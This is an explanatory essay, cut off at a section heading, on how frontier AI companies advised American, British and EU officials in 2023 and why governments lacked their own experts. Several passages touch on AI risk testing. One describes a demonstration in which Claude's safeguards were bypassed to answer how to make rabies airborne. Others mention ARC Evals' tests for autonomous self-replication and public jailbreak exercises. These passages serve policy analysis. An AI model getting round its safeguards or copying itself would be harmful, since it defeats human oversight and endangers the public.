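# Frontier AI companies as governments' technical advisers in 2023

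## The surge of official interest in AI in 2023 and the companies officials called

In 2023 governments in Washington, London and Brussels set out to make policy for a kind of artificial intelligence that few of their staff understood, and many officials took their questions to the companies building it. They repeatedly turned to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. These companies' chief executives, researchers and policy staff briefed legislators, met heads of government and proposed rules, some of which would have applied to their own products.

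The Deccan Herald news report *How nations are losing a global race to tackle AI's harms* (December 2023) described American lawmakers as "increasingly relying" on these companies and other AI makers to explain the technology and help create rules for it. The stronger claim that officials relied *mainly* on company staff needs checking. The White House fact sheet *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists meetings with researchers and with civil rights, labour and consumer groups alongside the one with chief executives.

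The episode raises two questions: why officials turned to these companies rather than to someone else, and how the advice affected both policy and the range of safety ideas that policymakers heard.

### How AI reached heads of government

On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could try for free. It runs on a large language model, a program that learns from enormous quantities of text to predict which words come next. On 14 March 2023, the company released GPT-4, a stronger model. OpenAI reported that it passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top tenth of test takers. AI policy existed before these releases, but politicians could now try the technology themselves.

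President Joe Biden did something close to that. Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signing new AI order*, report that he saw AI-made fake images of himself and his dog, and heard software that could clone a voice from three seconds of recording. He believed the government had acted too late on social media, and he told his staff that "we can't move at a normal government pace." His cabinet and his science advisory council each took up AI at two meetings. (His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, added that a Tom Cruise film about a rogue AI, which the president watched at Camp David, gave him more to worry about.)

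Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had given tutorials on AI in Washington for years, usually to a handful of aides. After ChatGPT's release, Deccan Herald reported, lawmakers and aides packed the room. "We're not experts," said Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, who hosted a dinner in May 2023 for OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and more than 50 lawmakers.

A lack of consultation cannot fully explain the scramble, because officials in Brussels had started early and consulted widely. The European Union picked 52 academics, computer scientists and lawyers to advise it in 2018, and in April 2021 it published a 125-page draft of its AI Act. The draft regulated uses of AI, such as hiring, school admissions and policing, and did not mention the kind of model behind ChatGPT. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who advised the European Commission, had pointed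 to this gap in 20 pages of comments on a draft, saying that its list of high-risk applications left out most AI systems. *ChatGPT broke the EU plan to regulate AI* (Volpicelli, 2023) reports that the EU's rulemakers were reworking their plan by March 2023.

Legislative activity on AI also increased, though some of the counts are less reliable than they look. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) counted 181 AI-related bills in the US Congress in 2023, up from 88 the year before, and found that mentions of AI in legislatures around the world rose from 1,247 to 2,175. A later edition, Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*, puts the 2023 figure for mentions at 1,557 across 75 countries, so the size of the increase in mentions depends a good deal on who does the counting and what they include.

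The main official steps of the year, by date:

- **4 May:** Vice President Kamala Harris meets the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google at the White House.
- **16 May:** Altman testifies before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee.
- **24 May:** The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.
- **26 May:** Sunak meets Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and of its parent, Alphabet.
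- **June:** Biden meets AI researchers and civil society advocates in San Francisco.
- **July:** Harris convenes consumer protection, labour and civil rights leaders.
- **21 July:** Seven companies announce voluntary commitments on safety, which have no legal force, at the White House.
- **September:** Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, hosts technology executives and lawmakers behind closed doors.
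- **30 October:** Biden signs an executive order on AI.
- **1–2 November:** Britain hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and announces its AI Safety Institute.
- **9 December:** EU negotiators reach a deal on the AI Act.

### The four companies and the "frontier"

OpenAI, based in San Francisco, made ChatGPT and GPT-4. Microsoft, its largest backer, had invested since 2019, announced a further multibillion-dollar investment in January 2023, and built OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine the next month. Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with its Google Brain group in April 2023 to form Google DeepMind. Former OpenAI employees, including Clark and Dario Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021, with Amodei as chief executive. Anthropic makes the Claude models and took money from Google and Amazon in 2023.

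London South East's *Sunak, AI leaders discuss existential threats, disinformation fears* identified Sunak's guests on 24 May as the heads of Microsoft-backed OpenAI, an Alphabet subsidiary and Anthropic. Such ties matter when counting opinions, because an official who heard the same view from OpenAI and Microsoft had heard it from two firms with a financial stake in the same models. The companies were also rivals and did not agree on everything.

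The White House invited OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic to its May meeting, but not Meta, which was spending tens of billions of dollars on AI. *The White House on why Mark Zuckerberg wasn't invited* (Mollman, 2023) quotes an administration official as saying the meeting was for companies "currently leading in the space, especially on the consumer-facing product side." That description fits OpenAI, Microsoft and Google well enough, but it fits Anthropic rather badly, since Anthropic did not open its own public chat site until July. The official White House readout (2023) refers more loosely to companies "at the forefront of AI innovation." Neither description mentions knowledge of safety or any other qualification for giving advice.

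*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which in 2023 only a few companies could train. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but stopped being one once better models appeared. On 26 July 2023, five days after the White House commitments, the four companies founded an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. Their joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, defines frontier models as large-scale models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Taken literally, this definition excludes every model already on the market and covers only the next generation. Only organisations that developed and deployed frontier models "as defined by the Forum" could join.

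The Forum promised safety research, shared best practices, and channels for passing information about risks between companies and governments. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, described it as possibly the first true AI lobby. Both descriptions can be right. The word "frontier" was also spreading. In May the British government was setting up a "Foundation Model Taskforce", according to UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), and by the autumn the same team was called the Frontier AI Taskforce. Officials and companies had come to share the word, though this doesn't prove that the companies supplied it.

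### The policy teams

At the start of 2023, OpenAI had a tiny policy team, the staff who deal with governments and write on regulation. Computing's *OpenAI expands lobbying team to shape AI regulation*, drawing on the *Financial Times*, puts its global affairs staff at three people then and 35 by mid-2024. David Robinson, the company's head of policy planning, recalled that when ChatGPT had 100 million users, a senior figure might want a conversation and "there was nobody who could pick up the phone".

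Comparable headcounts for Anthropic and Google DeepMind are hard to find. Google and Microsoft had much larger lobbying operations. Deccan Herald counted 169 lobbyists for the two companies combined in the first half of 2023, and reported that Anthropic had recently hired two outside lobbying firms.

The people who led this work are easier to document:

- **OpenAI:** Anna Makanju, vice president of global affairs. The Obama Foundation's *Anna Makanju* records eight years in the Obama administration, including a spell as a senior policy adviser to the vice president, who was then Joe Biden. She had also worked on technology regulation at Facebook.
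- **Anthropic:** Clark led the policy team. Michael Sellitto, head of geopolitics and security, had been a director for cybersecurity policy on the National Security Council staff from 2015 to 2018, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Michael Sellitto* (2023).
- **Google DeepMind:** Nicklas Lundblad, head of global policy and public affairs, had earlier run Google's policy work in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, as the OECD's *Nicklas Lundblad* sets out. Tom Lue served as general counsel and head of governance before he took charge of the policy teams. He had been a senior lawyer at the White House budget office, according to Stanford University's *Tom Lue*.
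- **Google and Microsoft:** Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, and Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, spoke for their companies when the Forum launched.

Several of these people had worked in the White House, so an official who called one of them might well be calling a former colleague. Most of the group were lawyers or former officials who had never trained a model, so others had to do much of the technical explaining.

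"Policy teams" is shorthand, since much of the advice on record came from people outside them. All four company representatives at the White House on 4 May were chief executives, and so were all three of Sunak's guests on 24 May. The group on 21 July was more mixed. *White House, Tech Leaders Agree on Safe AI Practices* (Yao, 2023) lists chief executives (Amodei for Anthropic), company presidents (Smith for Microsoft, Greg Brockman for OpenAI) and heads of global affairs (Walker for Google). Researchers took part in less public work. Clark and Deep Ganguli, a member of Anthropic's research staff, wrote the paper behind many of the briefings given by Clark's team.

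The companies' policy teams also changed substantially after 2023. At OpenAI, Chris Lehane, a veteran of the Clinton White House and of political fights for Airbnb and the cryptocurrency industry, replaced Makanju in August 2024. Lapowsky's *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight* describes a much more combative operation under him. Anthropic was tripling its policy team in March 2026, with Sarah Heck taking over from Clark as head of public policy, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up D.C. presence* (2026). OpenAI was still adding senior staff that September, according to Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026).

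### Explaining, recommending and lobbying

A company adviser meeting with officials could explain how the technology worked and what it could do, recommend a rule, or lobby for an outcome that suited the adviser's employer. The problem was that one person could sincerely do all three in an hour without saying when they moved from one to another.

In an unusually frank online comment from early 2023, Clark wrote that his team educated policymakers about how AI systems change as they grow, pushed "a few specific things that we care about", and answered requests, which had multiplied since ChatGPT's release. One of the specific things was better measurement of AI safety through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for technical standards. He said the team aimed to give impartial advice, including on points that did not help Anthropic. The advice may well have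 been good, but Clark also gave a second motive for offering it. He expected that as the stakes rose, policymakers would put more weight on the advice of laboratories that "showed up" before it was strategic to do so.

In a demonstration for the Congressional AI Caucus, a group of members interested in the subject, Clark bypassed Claude's safeguards so that it complied when he asked how to make rabies airborne. The demonstration was honest and unflattering, since it exposed the weakness of his own company's product. It also supported his recommendation, made in meetings at the time, that governments should measure and monitor AI systems. It is less clear whether the demonstration helped Anthropic commercially, though a company that markets itself on safety stands to gain when legislators worry about safety.

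When Altman testified before the Senate, Senator John Kennedy told the witnesses, "Talk in plain English and tell us what rules to implement," as quoted in Axios' *AI leaders*. Altman proposed safety testing before release, independent audits, and a new agency to license the most capable systems. Under licensing, developers would need the government's permission before training or releasing certain models. Some people in the industry feared that early regulation would lock in the current leaders, including OpenAI. Altman has since backed away from the licensing proposal, according to Lapowsky.

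Lobbying records do not help much in telling these roles apart. Bloomberg Law's *Former Schumer aide on Akin team lobbying for OpenAI* found that OpenAI disclosed no lobbying of Congress before the fourth quarter of 2023, yet Altman had met more than 100 members of Congress in the first half of the year, according to Deccan Herald. Mark Fagan, a Harvard lecturer who has written a book on lobbying, told Confino that any attempt by an organisation to influence policymaking can count as lobbying. That definition is a sensible default for judging motives but too broad for judging results, because it covers both a correct explanation of how a model works and a request for a loophole.

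Critics of arrangements like these most often allege *regulatory capture*, which is industry influence on policymakers that produces a policy outcome against the public interest. The definition requires both the influence and the harmful outcome. A long list of meetings shows access, and perhaps influence, but a company's influence can also produce a rule that benefits the public. Fagan holds policymakers, not companies, responsible for preventing undue influence. Policymakers can do this only if they have someone available who can tell an explanation from a sales pitch, and Lieu's remark suggests that Congress seldom did.

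## Why governments lacked their own experts and found few independent ones

When Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the new AI taskforce in Britain's technology department in June 2023, the department employed roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher. The researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had three years' experience and had paused his doctorate to join that April. Hogarth published these figures in September in the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report (2023). Rajkumar was therefore the only researcher in the department who could check what the three company heads told Sunak when they met in May.

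Governments struggled to hire more experts because the companies offered much higher pay and controlled access to the models. Few experts outside government had worked with frontier models, and many of those few had gained their knowledge at the companies or with the companies' permission.

### Staffing

The British number covers only one department and counts only people with experience of researching the most capable models. It leaves out the data scientists in Downing Street, the specialists in the intelligence agencies and the staff of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI. Hogarth also used it as the baseline for his own progress, so he had no reason to overstate it. But this department was responsible for AI policy, and one person cannot brief ministers, check companies' claims and run tests all at once. Hogarth called what was missing *state capacity*, meaning a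 government's own ability to understand and regulate a technology through its staff, skills, equipment and legal powers.

Nobody seems to have made the same count in Washington. The agency there that came closest to being a center of AI expertise was NIST, the standards agency that Clark wanted the government to use to measure AI safety. Government Executive's *Can NIST get it all done?* (2024) puts its staff at about 3,400 and its annual budget at just over $1.6 billion, but its staff also worked on cybersecurity, quantum computing and much else. NIST's budget request for fiscal 2024 included $5 million for AI research. GPT-4 alone cost something like $100 million to train and develop, according to Ben Brooks of the AI company Stability AI in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), the transcript of a House of Lords hearing that September.

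Congress then made the shortage worse. In fiscal 2024 it gave NIST $10 million to set up an AI Safety Institute but cut the agency's overall budget by more than 10%, according to *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (Robusto, 2025). The paper argues for more money on behalf of an advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation. FedScoop's *NIST would ‘have to consider’ workforce reductions if appropriations cut goes through* quotes the agency's director, Laurie Locascio, saying that momentum had halted in several critical areas. She also said that NIST would meet all its deadlines under Biden's executive order, so the cuts had not stopped its AI work. OpenAI was one of more than 90 organisations that backed NIST's next budget request, so at least one of the companies publicly supported a better-funded agency.

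The AI executive order is decent evidence that the federal government lacked expertise. It placed 150 requirements on federal agencies, and the largest group concerned finding AI talent, according to Axios' *AI executive order looms over underfunded agencies* (2024). Lawfare reported that Lynne Parker, a former deputy chief technology officer of the United States, described a talent "shortage" and said experts were leaving for private laboratories. Staffing figures for the White House science office, where she had worked, are harder to find.

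Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment as its in-house adviser on technology in 1972 and stopped funding it in 1995. At that time, the office had about 140 staff, who wrote long technical studies for committees. In 2023, members could still ask the Government Accountability Office or the Congressional Research Service, which cover technology among many other subjects. The European Commission had consulted outside experts years before ChatGPT, but it did not set up an AI Office to supervise general-purpose models until 2024. It is unclear how many of the Commission's staff understood such models in 2023.

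Officials without technical colleagues had to ask outsiders for advice, and they had no good way to judge which outsiders knew the most. The frontier AI companies could point to the systems they had built, which was evidence of expertise that no professor could match.

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, thought that industry should make the rules because government lacked the expertise. He told NBC in May 2023 that "there's no way a non-industry person can understand what is possible" and that "there's no one in the government who could get it right", as Futurism reported. He wanted the main companies to agree on limits among themselves, according to Hetzner (2023), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation*. Schmidt knew government well, having chaired a national commission on AI that recommended $40 billion of federal spending. He also had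 money at stake, since Anthropic had named him among its investors in 2021.

Hogarth quoted Schmidt's remark about government in his progress report and replied, "This cannot be true if society is to successfully navigate this rate of progress". Read literally, the reply infers what is true from what society needs. His plan to hire people until Schmidt was wrong was a better answer, because the remark described who worked in government in May 2023 and gave no reason why that had to stay the same. The shortage has persisted, however. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) still calls expertise inside key institutions, above all government bodies, "uncomfortably scarce", though GovAI, a British research centre on AI governance, trains people for such jobs and so has an interest in saying this.

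### Pay, prestige and the new doctorates

Eleven weeks into the job, Hogarth told the Lords committee that he had hired 10 people with real frontier expertise. He said private employers were offering such people ten times as much to stay. Baroness Harding, a member of the committee, said the taskforce's £100 million "does buy you quite a lot of them". The taskforce had enough money to hire many more than 10 people, so the obstacles were how much a government could pay each of them and how many were willing to leave their jobs.

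In its second report, at the end of October, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) called persuading leading researchers to join the government its hardest challenge. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," Hogarth wrote. He thought researchers were drawn to the companies by prestige and the chance to learn as well as by money. Researchers who wanted to work on the most capable models had to join the companies that had them, and could lose more knowledge than salary by spending a year away.

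American pay scales had a similar problem, though Hogarth's multiple described only British offers. The main federal pay scale stopped at $183,500 in 2023. Top university pay was about the same. According to Stanford HAI, the median full professor of computer science in the United States earned $181,610 for nine months in 2022, and the median assistant professor earned $119,030. Universities were also struggling to hire. Of the North American faculty posts left unfilled in 2022, 55% were unfilled because candidates turned down the offer, up from 34% in 2011. Stanford HAI could not tell whether those candidates had gone to companies or to other universities.

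The clearest figures are for people starting their careers. In the United States and Canada, 70.7% of new AI PhDs in 2022 took jobs in industry (280 people), 20.0% in academia (79) and just under 0.8% in government (three). Only 182 of the 297 departments surveyed replied, so the true numbers were higher, but the number entering government would still have been very small. In 2011, industry and academia had each taken about 41%. Government's share had been near 0.7% for five years, so ChatGPT did not cause the shortage, although it only began to matter in 2023.

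First jobs are an imperfect measure, since people can move to government later and some experts, such as Rajkumar, have no doctorate. But movement out of industry was slowing, at least into universities, where the share of new computer science faculty recruited from industry fell from 13% in 2019 to 7% in 2022.

Companies had also become the main place to learn the work. Stanford HAI's *2023 AI Index Report* (2023) found that academic groups released most of the significant machine learning models until 2014, but that in 2022 companies produced 32 and universities three. Hogarth told the committee that researchers such as Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had left academia because start-ups could raise the money for computing power. In his second report, he called the result a "compute divide", in which public researchers could not run the experiments that company researchers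 ran every week. Even a well-paid civil servant might therefore have had little computing power to work with.

The flow of doctorates has since shifted a little. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found 22% more new AI doctorates in 2024 than in 2022, with all of the growth going to academia. Industry still took 62.75% of the 2024 group, and government's share stayed below 5% throughout, according to Stanford HAI. (The 2026 edition calls industry's share flat over those two years, so the gap from the older 70.7% looks like a revision of the data and not a real fall.)

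### What only OpenAI could know about GPT-4

Even if a government had hired experts in time, they would still have lacked much of the information they needed, because OpenAI published unusually little about GPT-4. The GPT-4 technical report left out the model's size and design, the hardware and computation used to train it, and the make-up of its training data. It gave competition and safety as the reasons. An official who wanted to know how much computation GPT-4 had taken, or what OpenAI expected of the next model, had to ask OpenAI.

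*Model access* is permission to test a company's model. It ranges from ordinary public use to testing before release or inspecting the model's internals. In 2023 anyone could pay to use GPT-4 as a chatbot, and developers could send it questions in bulk through a programming interface. This was enough to measure how often the model made mistakes, whether it treated groups of people differently, and whether cleverly worded requests got past its safeguards. Brooks told the Lords committee about a public exercise in Las Vegas that August, which the White House had announced in advance. Participants sent hundreds of thousands of messages to try to make language models misbehave.

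Before release, OpenAI trained GPT-4 to refuse dangerous requests. If the model declines to explain how to grow a pathogen, a tester with only public access cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or has been trained to withhold it. The difference matters because someone who stole the model might be able to remove the refusals. To find out, a tester needs an earlier version without the refusal training, or permission to *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further on chosen examples. To study how the model arrives at an answer, a researcher needs its weights, the set of numbers that training produces. OpenAI's staff had all of this months before the public saw GPT-4.

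A few outsiders had more access. ARC Evals, a non-profit group, worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test models before release for "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly a model's ability to copy itself to new computers, obtain money and keep itself running. This was a *dangerous-capability evaluation*, a test of whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. But according to OpenAI, ARC Evals could not fine-tune GPT-4 and did not have the final version that the company released.

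OpenAI gave that account in GPT-4's system card, a document on the model's safety testing. Hogarth told the committee that the people behind it had made a "really earnest effort". He also said that governments could not go on relying on companies "marking their own homework". The two remarks are broadly consistent, since an outside reader could see which tests OpenAI had chosen to describe but could not rerun most of them or learn which tests it had left out.

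Economists call it an *information asymmetry* when a regulated company knows things that the regulator needs and cannot easily check. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, held in early 2024. This asymmetry came up in nine of them, together with companies' ability to choose what information they release. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models, so the companies' views are missing.

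Downloadable models were a partial solution. The week before the Lords hearing, a team with funding from the government of Abu Dhabi released a language model that, according to Brooks, rivalled GPT-3.5, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Brooks's company, Stability AI, also released open models, so he had a commercial interest in praising them. Anyone with enough computing power could examine the new model's inner workings or retrain it. Researchers could use such a model to study why language models make things up, but not to find out what GPT-4, the model ministers were asking about, could do.

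Companies chose this secrecy and could partly reverse it. OpenAI had given ARC Evals access, and in June 2023 several companies promised the British taskforce early and deeper access. At the end of October the taskforce was still working with them to secure it. Companies have since tended to disclose less about training. United Nations University found that by 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all released systems without revealing basic facts such as the number of parameters or the size of the dataset.

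### Answers in weeks

Jean Innes, the incoming head of the Alan Turing Institute, compared AI with fertility treatment when she spoke to the Lords committee. Britain passed its law on in vitro fertilisation in 1990, 12 years after the first success in 1978, following a long inquiry led by the philosopher Mary Warnock. "We do not have 12 years," Innes said. Hogarth added that universities had held much of the expertise on fertility treatment, so the state could find its advisers there.

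Officials in 2023 gave themselves only weeks to do their work. The voluntary commitments came in July, 11 weeks after the White House's May meeting. The British taskforce was 18 weeks old when it prepared its demonstrations of AI risk for the Bletchley summit.

Governments cannot hire experts that quickly through their normal processes. An agency has to request money, wait for the legislature to approve it, create a post and find someone to fill it. In January 2024, more than two months after Biden's order gave NIST new duties, four senators were still requesting the $10 million needed to launch NIST's AI Safety Institute. Academic research is also slow. A professor who begins a careful study in May won't have an answer for a minister in July, whereas a company could send someone who had already run the tests.

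The companies also had trouble keeping up, as Robinson's story about OpenAI having nobody to pick up the phone suggests. They were partly responsible for the hurry, because they decided when the next models would appear. Hogarth's October report forecast that a handful of companies would finish training much stronger models in the first half of 2024. That forecast was a reason to act quickly, but a government had few ways to check it other than asking the same companies.

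### The organisations outside

An *independent expert* on frontier AI has technical knowledge of it and is neither employed nor funded by a company that develops it. Hogarth's taskforce looked for such experts in 2023 and had 11 partner organisations by the end of October. The table covers the best known of these, plus GovAI and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Reliable staff counts for 2023 are scarce, but the organisations in the table were small, except for RAND, a large research institute with only a small part of its staff working on AI.

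| Organisation | Technical work | Ties to AI companies and their investors |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals | Tests for dangerous capabilities | Needed OpenAI's and Anthropic's permission for early testing. Paul Christiano, co-founder of its parent body, had run a research team at OpenAI |
| Redwood Research | Safety research on language models | Grants from Open Philanthropy |
| Center for AI Safety | Safety research, computing power for academics | Grants from Open Philanthropy. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, advised Elon Musk's company xAI |
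| RAND | Security and biological risks | Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, became a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Trail of Bits | Cybersecurity | Heidy Khlaaf, who led its work for the taskforce, had led a safety evaluation at OpenAI |
| Collective Intelligence Project | Public input into how models behave | Worked with Anthropic on a set of rules for a model that members of the public helped to write |
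| CSET | Policy research and data on AI | Grants from Open Philanthropy |
| GovAI | Research on AI governance | Wrote about regulation with staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind |

Some of these ties are more serious than others. People who used to work at OpenAI often know how a frontier model works because of that job, and they can criticise the company freely once they have left. (Christiano's position was more complicated, since he became a trustee of Anthropic's trust in the same year as Matheny.) The need for continuing access is a bigger worry. ARC Evals could test the next model early only if its developer agreed, so embarrassing the developer could have put that access at risk. Whether this ever softened a result is unknown.

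Open Philanthropy, which funded much of this field, got most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models, according to Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*. Its grants did not come from the AI companies, although Moskovitz, like Schmidt, had invested in Anthropic. Matsakis argued that several of the new groups belonged to one ideological tradition, whose main concern was AI displacing humans as the most powerful beings on Earth, and that lawmakers needed to hear from people outside it. An official who asked one of these groups to check a company's claims got someone the company didn't employ, but quite possibly someone who shared its view of which risks came first.

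University researchers were the obvious alternative, and the taskforce recruited Yarin Gal from Oxford and David Krueger from Cambridge. But universities also had ties to companies. In 10 of the interviews by Wei and colleagues, experts described companies steering research agendas or promoting particular researchers, who could then influence policymakers. Academics with company ties could still criticise the industry. Neil Lawrence, the DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning at Cambridge, warned the Lords committee that large technology firms wanted closed systems and that there was "a very serious danger of regulatory capture".

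Even Hogarth, the official in charge of building independent expertise, had conflicts of interest. He had invested in AI companies, and he told the committee that he was selling valuable holdings to take an unpaid job. In 2023 it was hard to find anyone with deep knowledge of frontier AI and no past or present connection to the firms that made it.

### Was expertise really scarce?

Many researchers would dispute that governments lacked experts and could find few independent ones. NIST describes its team as including "some of the top AI and standards experts in the world", and it published a framework for managing AI risks in January 2023, before GPT-4 came out. Academics, auditors and civil rights researchers had spent years studying the harms of AI in hiring, policing and lending. They had also shown that outsiders could find flaws in large companies' products. In *Gender Shades* (2018),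 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' face-analysis products, including Microsoft's, without inside access. The products misjudged the sex of up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

The strength of the objection depends on what an official wanted to know. A regulator asking whether a hiring tool rejected qualified applicants because of their race needed the tool's decisions and a good statistician, but nobody from a frontier laboratory. Officials needed lawyers to advise on who should be liable when a chatbot gives harmful advice, and teachers to advise on how schools should handle AI-written essays. Outsiders could also measure errors and bias in GPT-4 through the public interface, though they could not say what in its training had caused them. Company staff had no special authority on any of these subjects, and officials who went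 to them first did so for convenience.

Experts needed access to frontier models to answer officials' questions about what GPT-4 could do with its safeguards removed, how much stronger the next model was likely to be, or whether a developer's safety tests were any good. Years of work on biased algorithms did not prepare them to answer these questions, and a doctorate in machine learning was not enough without that access.

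The companies did not have all of the relevant knowledge either. To judge whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, a tester has to know what building one involves and where people usually fail. Hogarth told the committee that companies had been trying to work out the national security implications of their software internally, without links to government experts on those threats. That is why he put the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, on his advisory board alongside AI researchers. Schmidt's claim that only industry could understand what was possible is therefore wrong about the gravest risks, because companies and governments each had only part of the expertise needed to assess them.

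Harding pressed Hogarth on a different gap. She said his board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society, and noted that Warnock had been a philosopher, not a biologist. She doubted that a team of AI researchers could build good guardrails alone. Hogarth answered that the security risks were urgent and came first, that other members would follow, and that the board already had a family doctor, Helen Stokes-Lampard. His reply is reasonable for an 11-week-old team whose job was to test models. It is weaker as a defence of how governments chose advisers in general, because access to GPT-4 cannot settle how much risk the public should bear, or what it should get in return.

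Officials who wanted other advisers could find them. Dewey Murdick, the head of CSET, testified at a hearing on AI held by the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology on 22 June 2023 (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). The American government also had a standing National AI Advisory Committee, which published its first-year findings that year (NAIAC, 2023). The committee's vice chair was James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google.

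## How company advice reached officials, and how large the companies' share was

Officials could find advisers outside the four companies in 2023, and guest lists from several of that year's meetings show how often they did. The companies' chief executives were almost the only guests at the small meetings with national leaders, but the four companies held only a small minority of the seats at the larger gatherings.

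### The small meetings

In January 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered questions and previewed GPT-4 at an off-the-record breakfast for members of Congress, according to the New York Times article *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda*. These members therefore heard about the model from the head of the company that was going to sell it, about two months before the public could try it.

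On 4 May, Altman and the chief executives of Anthropic, Microsoft and Google met Harris and nine other senior officials, including the commerce secretary, the national security adviser and the head of the White House science office. The White House list of participants includes no academics, campaigners or union leaders. But the meeting was at least as much a warning as a consultation. Biden dropped in and told the companies that they had to make sure their products were safe before releasing them. The discussion then covered openness with policymakers, ways of checking that AI systems are safe, and protection against attackers.

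The chief executives promised to keep talking to the administration. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also agreed to take part in that summer's public test in Las Vegas, as CFO Dive reported. The voluntary commitments followed in July. (President Donald Trump's White House has since done something similar. It invited staff from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to review its own AI framework, according to Schwartz and Palazzolo, in *White House to Host AI Companies on Tuesday to Review AI Framework*.)

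About 60 lawmakers came to Lieu's dinner for Altman on 15 May and questioned him for more than two hours, according to Axios. Lieu has a degree in computer science and had already met Altman at OpenAI's offices in March, but most of the other lawmakers probably lacked the background to test what they heard. Altman appears to have been the only expert guest. Anna Eshoo, a Democrat who co-chaired the AI Caucus, said afterwards that members were learning a lot from him and that he was "so forthcoming".

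At the public Senate hearing the next day, senators heard more disagreement with Altman than the dinner guests had. It came from the other two witnesses. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, opposed the new agency that Altman wanted and said that rules should depend on how people use AI. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, supported an agency but argued that the companies could not be trusted to recommend rules by themselves, and he wanted independent scientists to check their compliance.

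In the best-known exchange, after Altman had described his proposed agency, Senator Kennedy asked him whether he would be qualified to administer the rules himself. Altman replied, "I love my current job," and offered to send recommendations of people who could run the agency, as Fox News (2023) reported. Kennedy may have been half joking, but he had asked the head of a company for rules and then asked if the same man would enforce them. The exchange is better evidence that Kennedy could think of few other candidates than of a plot by Altman, who turned the job down.

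Altman was due to brief House members again later that day, this time including the leadership. Over two days he would have spoken to a large group of representatives twice and to a Senate subcommittee once. Marcus and Montgomery were present to respond to him only in the Senate.

### Downing Street and the United Nations

Sunak's meeting with Altman, Amodei and Hassabis on 24 May was even smaller than the one at the White House. The UK government names only one other minister, Chloe Smith, then the science and technology secretary. The group discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", along with voluntary safety measures the companies were considering. The prime minister and the three company heads issued a joint statement afterwards, so the companies contributed to the public record of their own consultation. In the statement, the company heads agreed to work with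 the government to keep its approach up to date with the technology. This amounts to a standing advisory role, which no university, union or consumer group received at the meeting.

On 12 June, Sunak (2023), in *PM London Tech Week speech*, announced that the three companies had in return committed to give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. A week later, The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) pointed out that it was still unclear what they had agreed to share. Early access would let officials test a model before its release, while a company could perhaps provide priority access by moving the government up the queue for a model already on sale. In the same speech, Sunak promised technology founders the best country in the world to start, grow and invest in, so he was courting the same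 companies whose products his taskforce was supposed to examine.

Britain also brought a company adviser to the UN Security Council, where it held the presidency in July. In its *July 2023 Monthly Forecast* (2023), Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the council, expected the briefers to include Hassabis and Kai-Fu Lee, a technology investor. On 18 July, Clark, from a different company, and Yi Zeng, a state-employed scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, briefed the council instead, along with the UN secretary-general, António Guterres.

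According to the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), Clark told the council that governments could not leave AI to private companies and had to develop state capacity. He said there were no standards or even best practices for testing frontier systems, so companies had "an information advantage" over governments. Without investment in testing, he warned, the world risked regulatory capture. This warning is easier to believe because it did not obviously serve Anthropic. That reasoning does not extend to his remedy, better testing, which his team had been recommending in Washington all along. Guterres also told the council that governments had "a huge skills gap around AI", and said he was convening his own advisory board. The council had not planned to adopt anything at the meeting, so the meeting's effect on policy is difficult to trace.

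### The guest list at Bletchley

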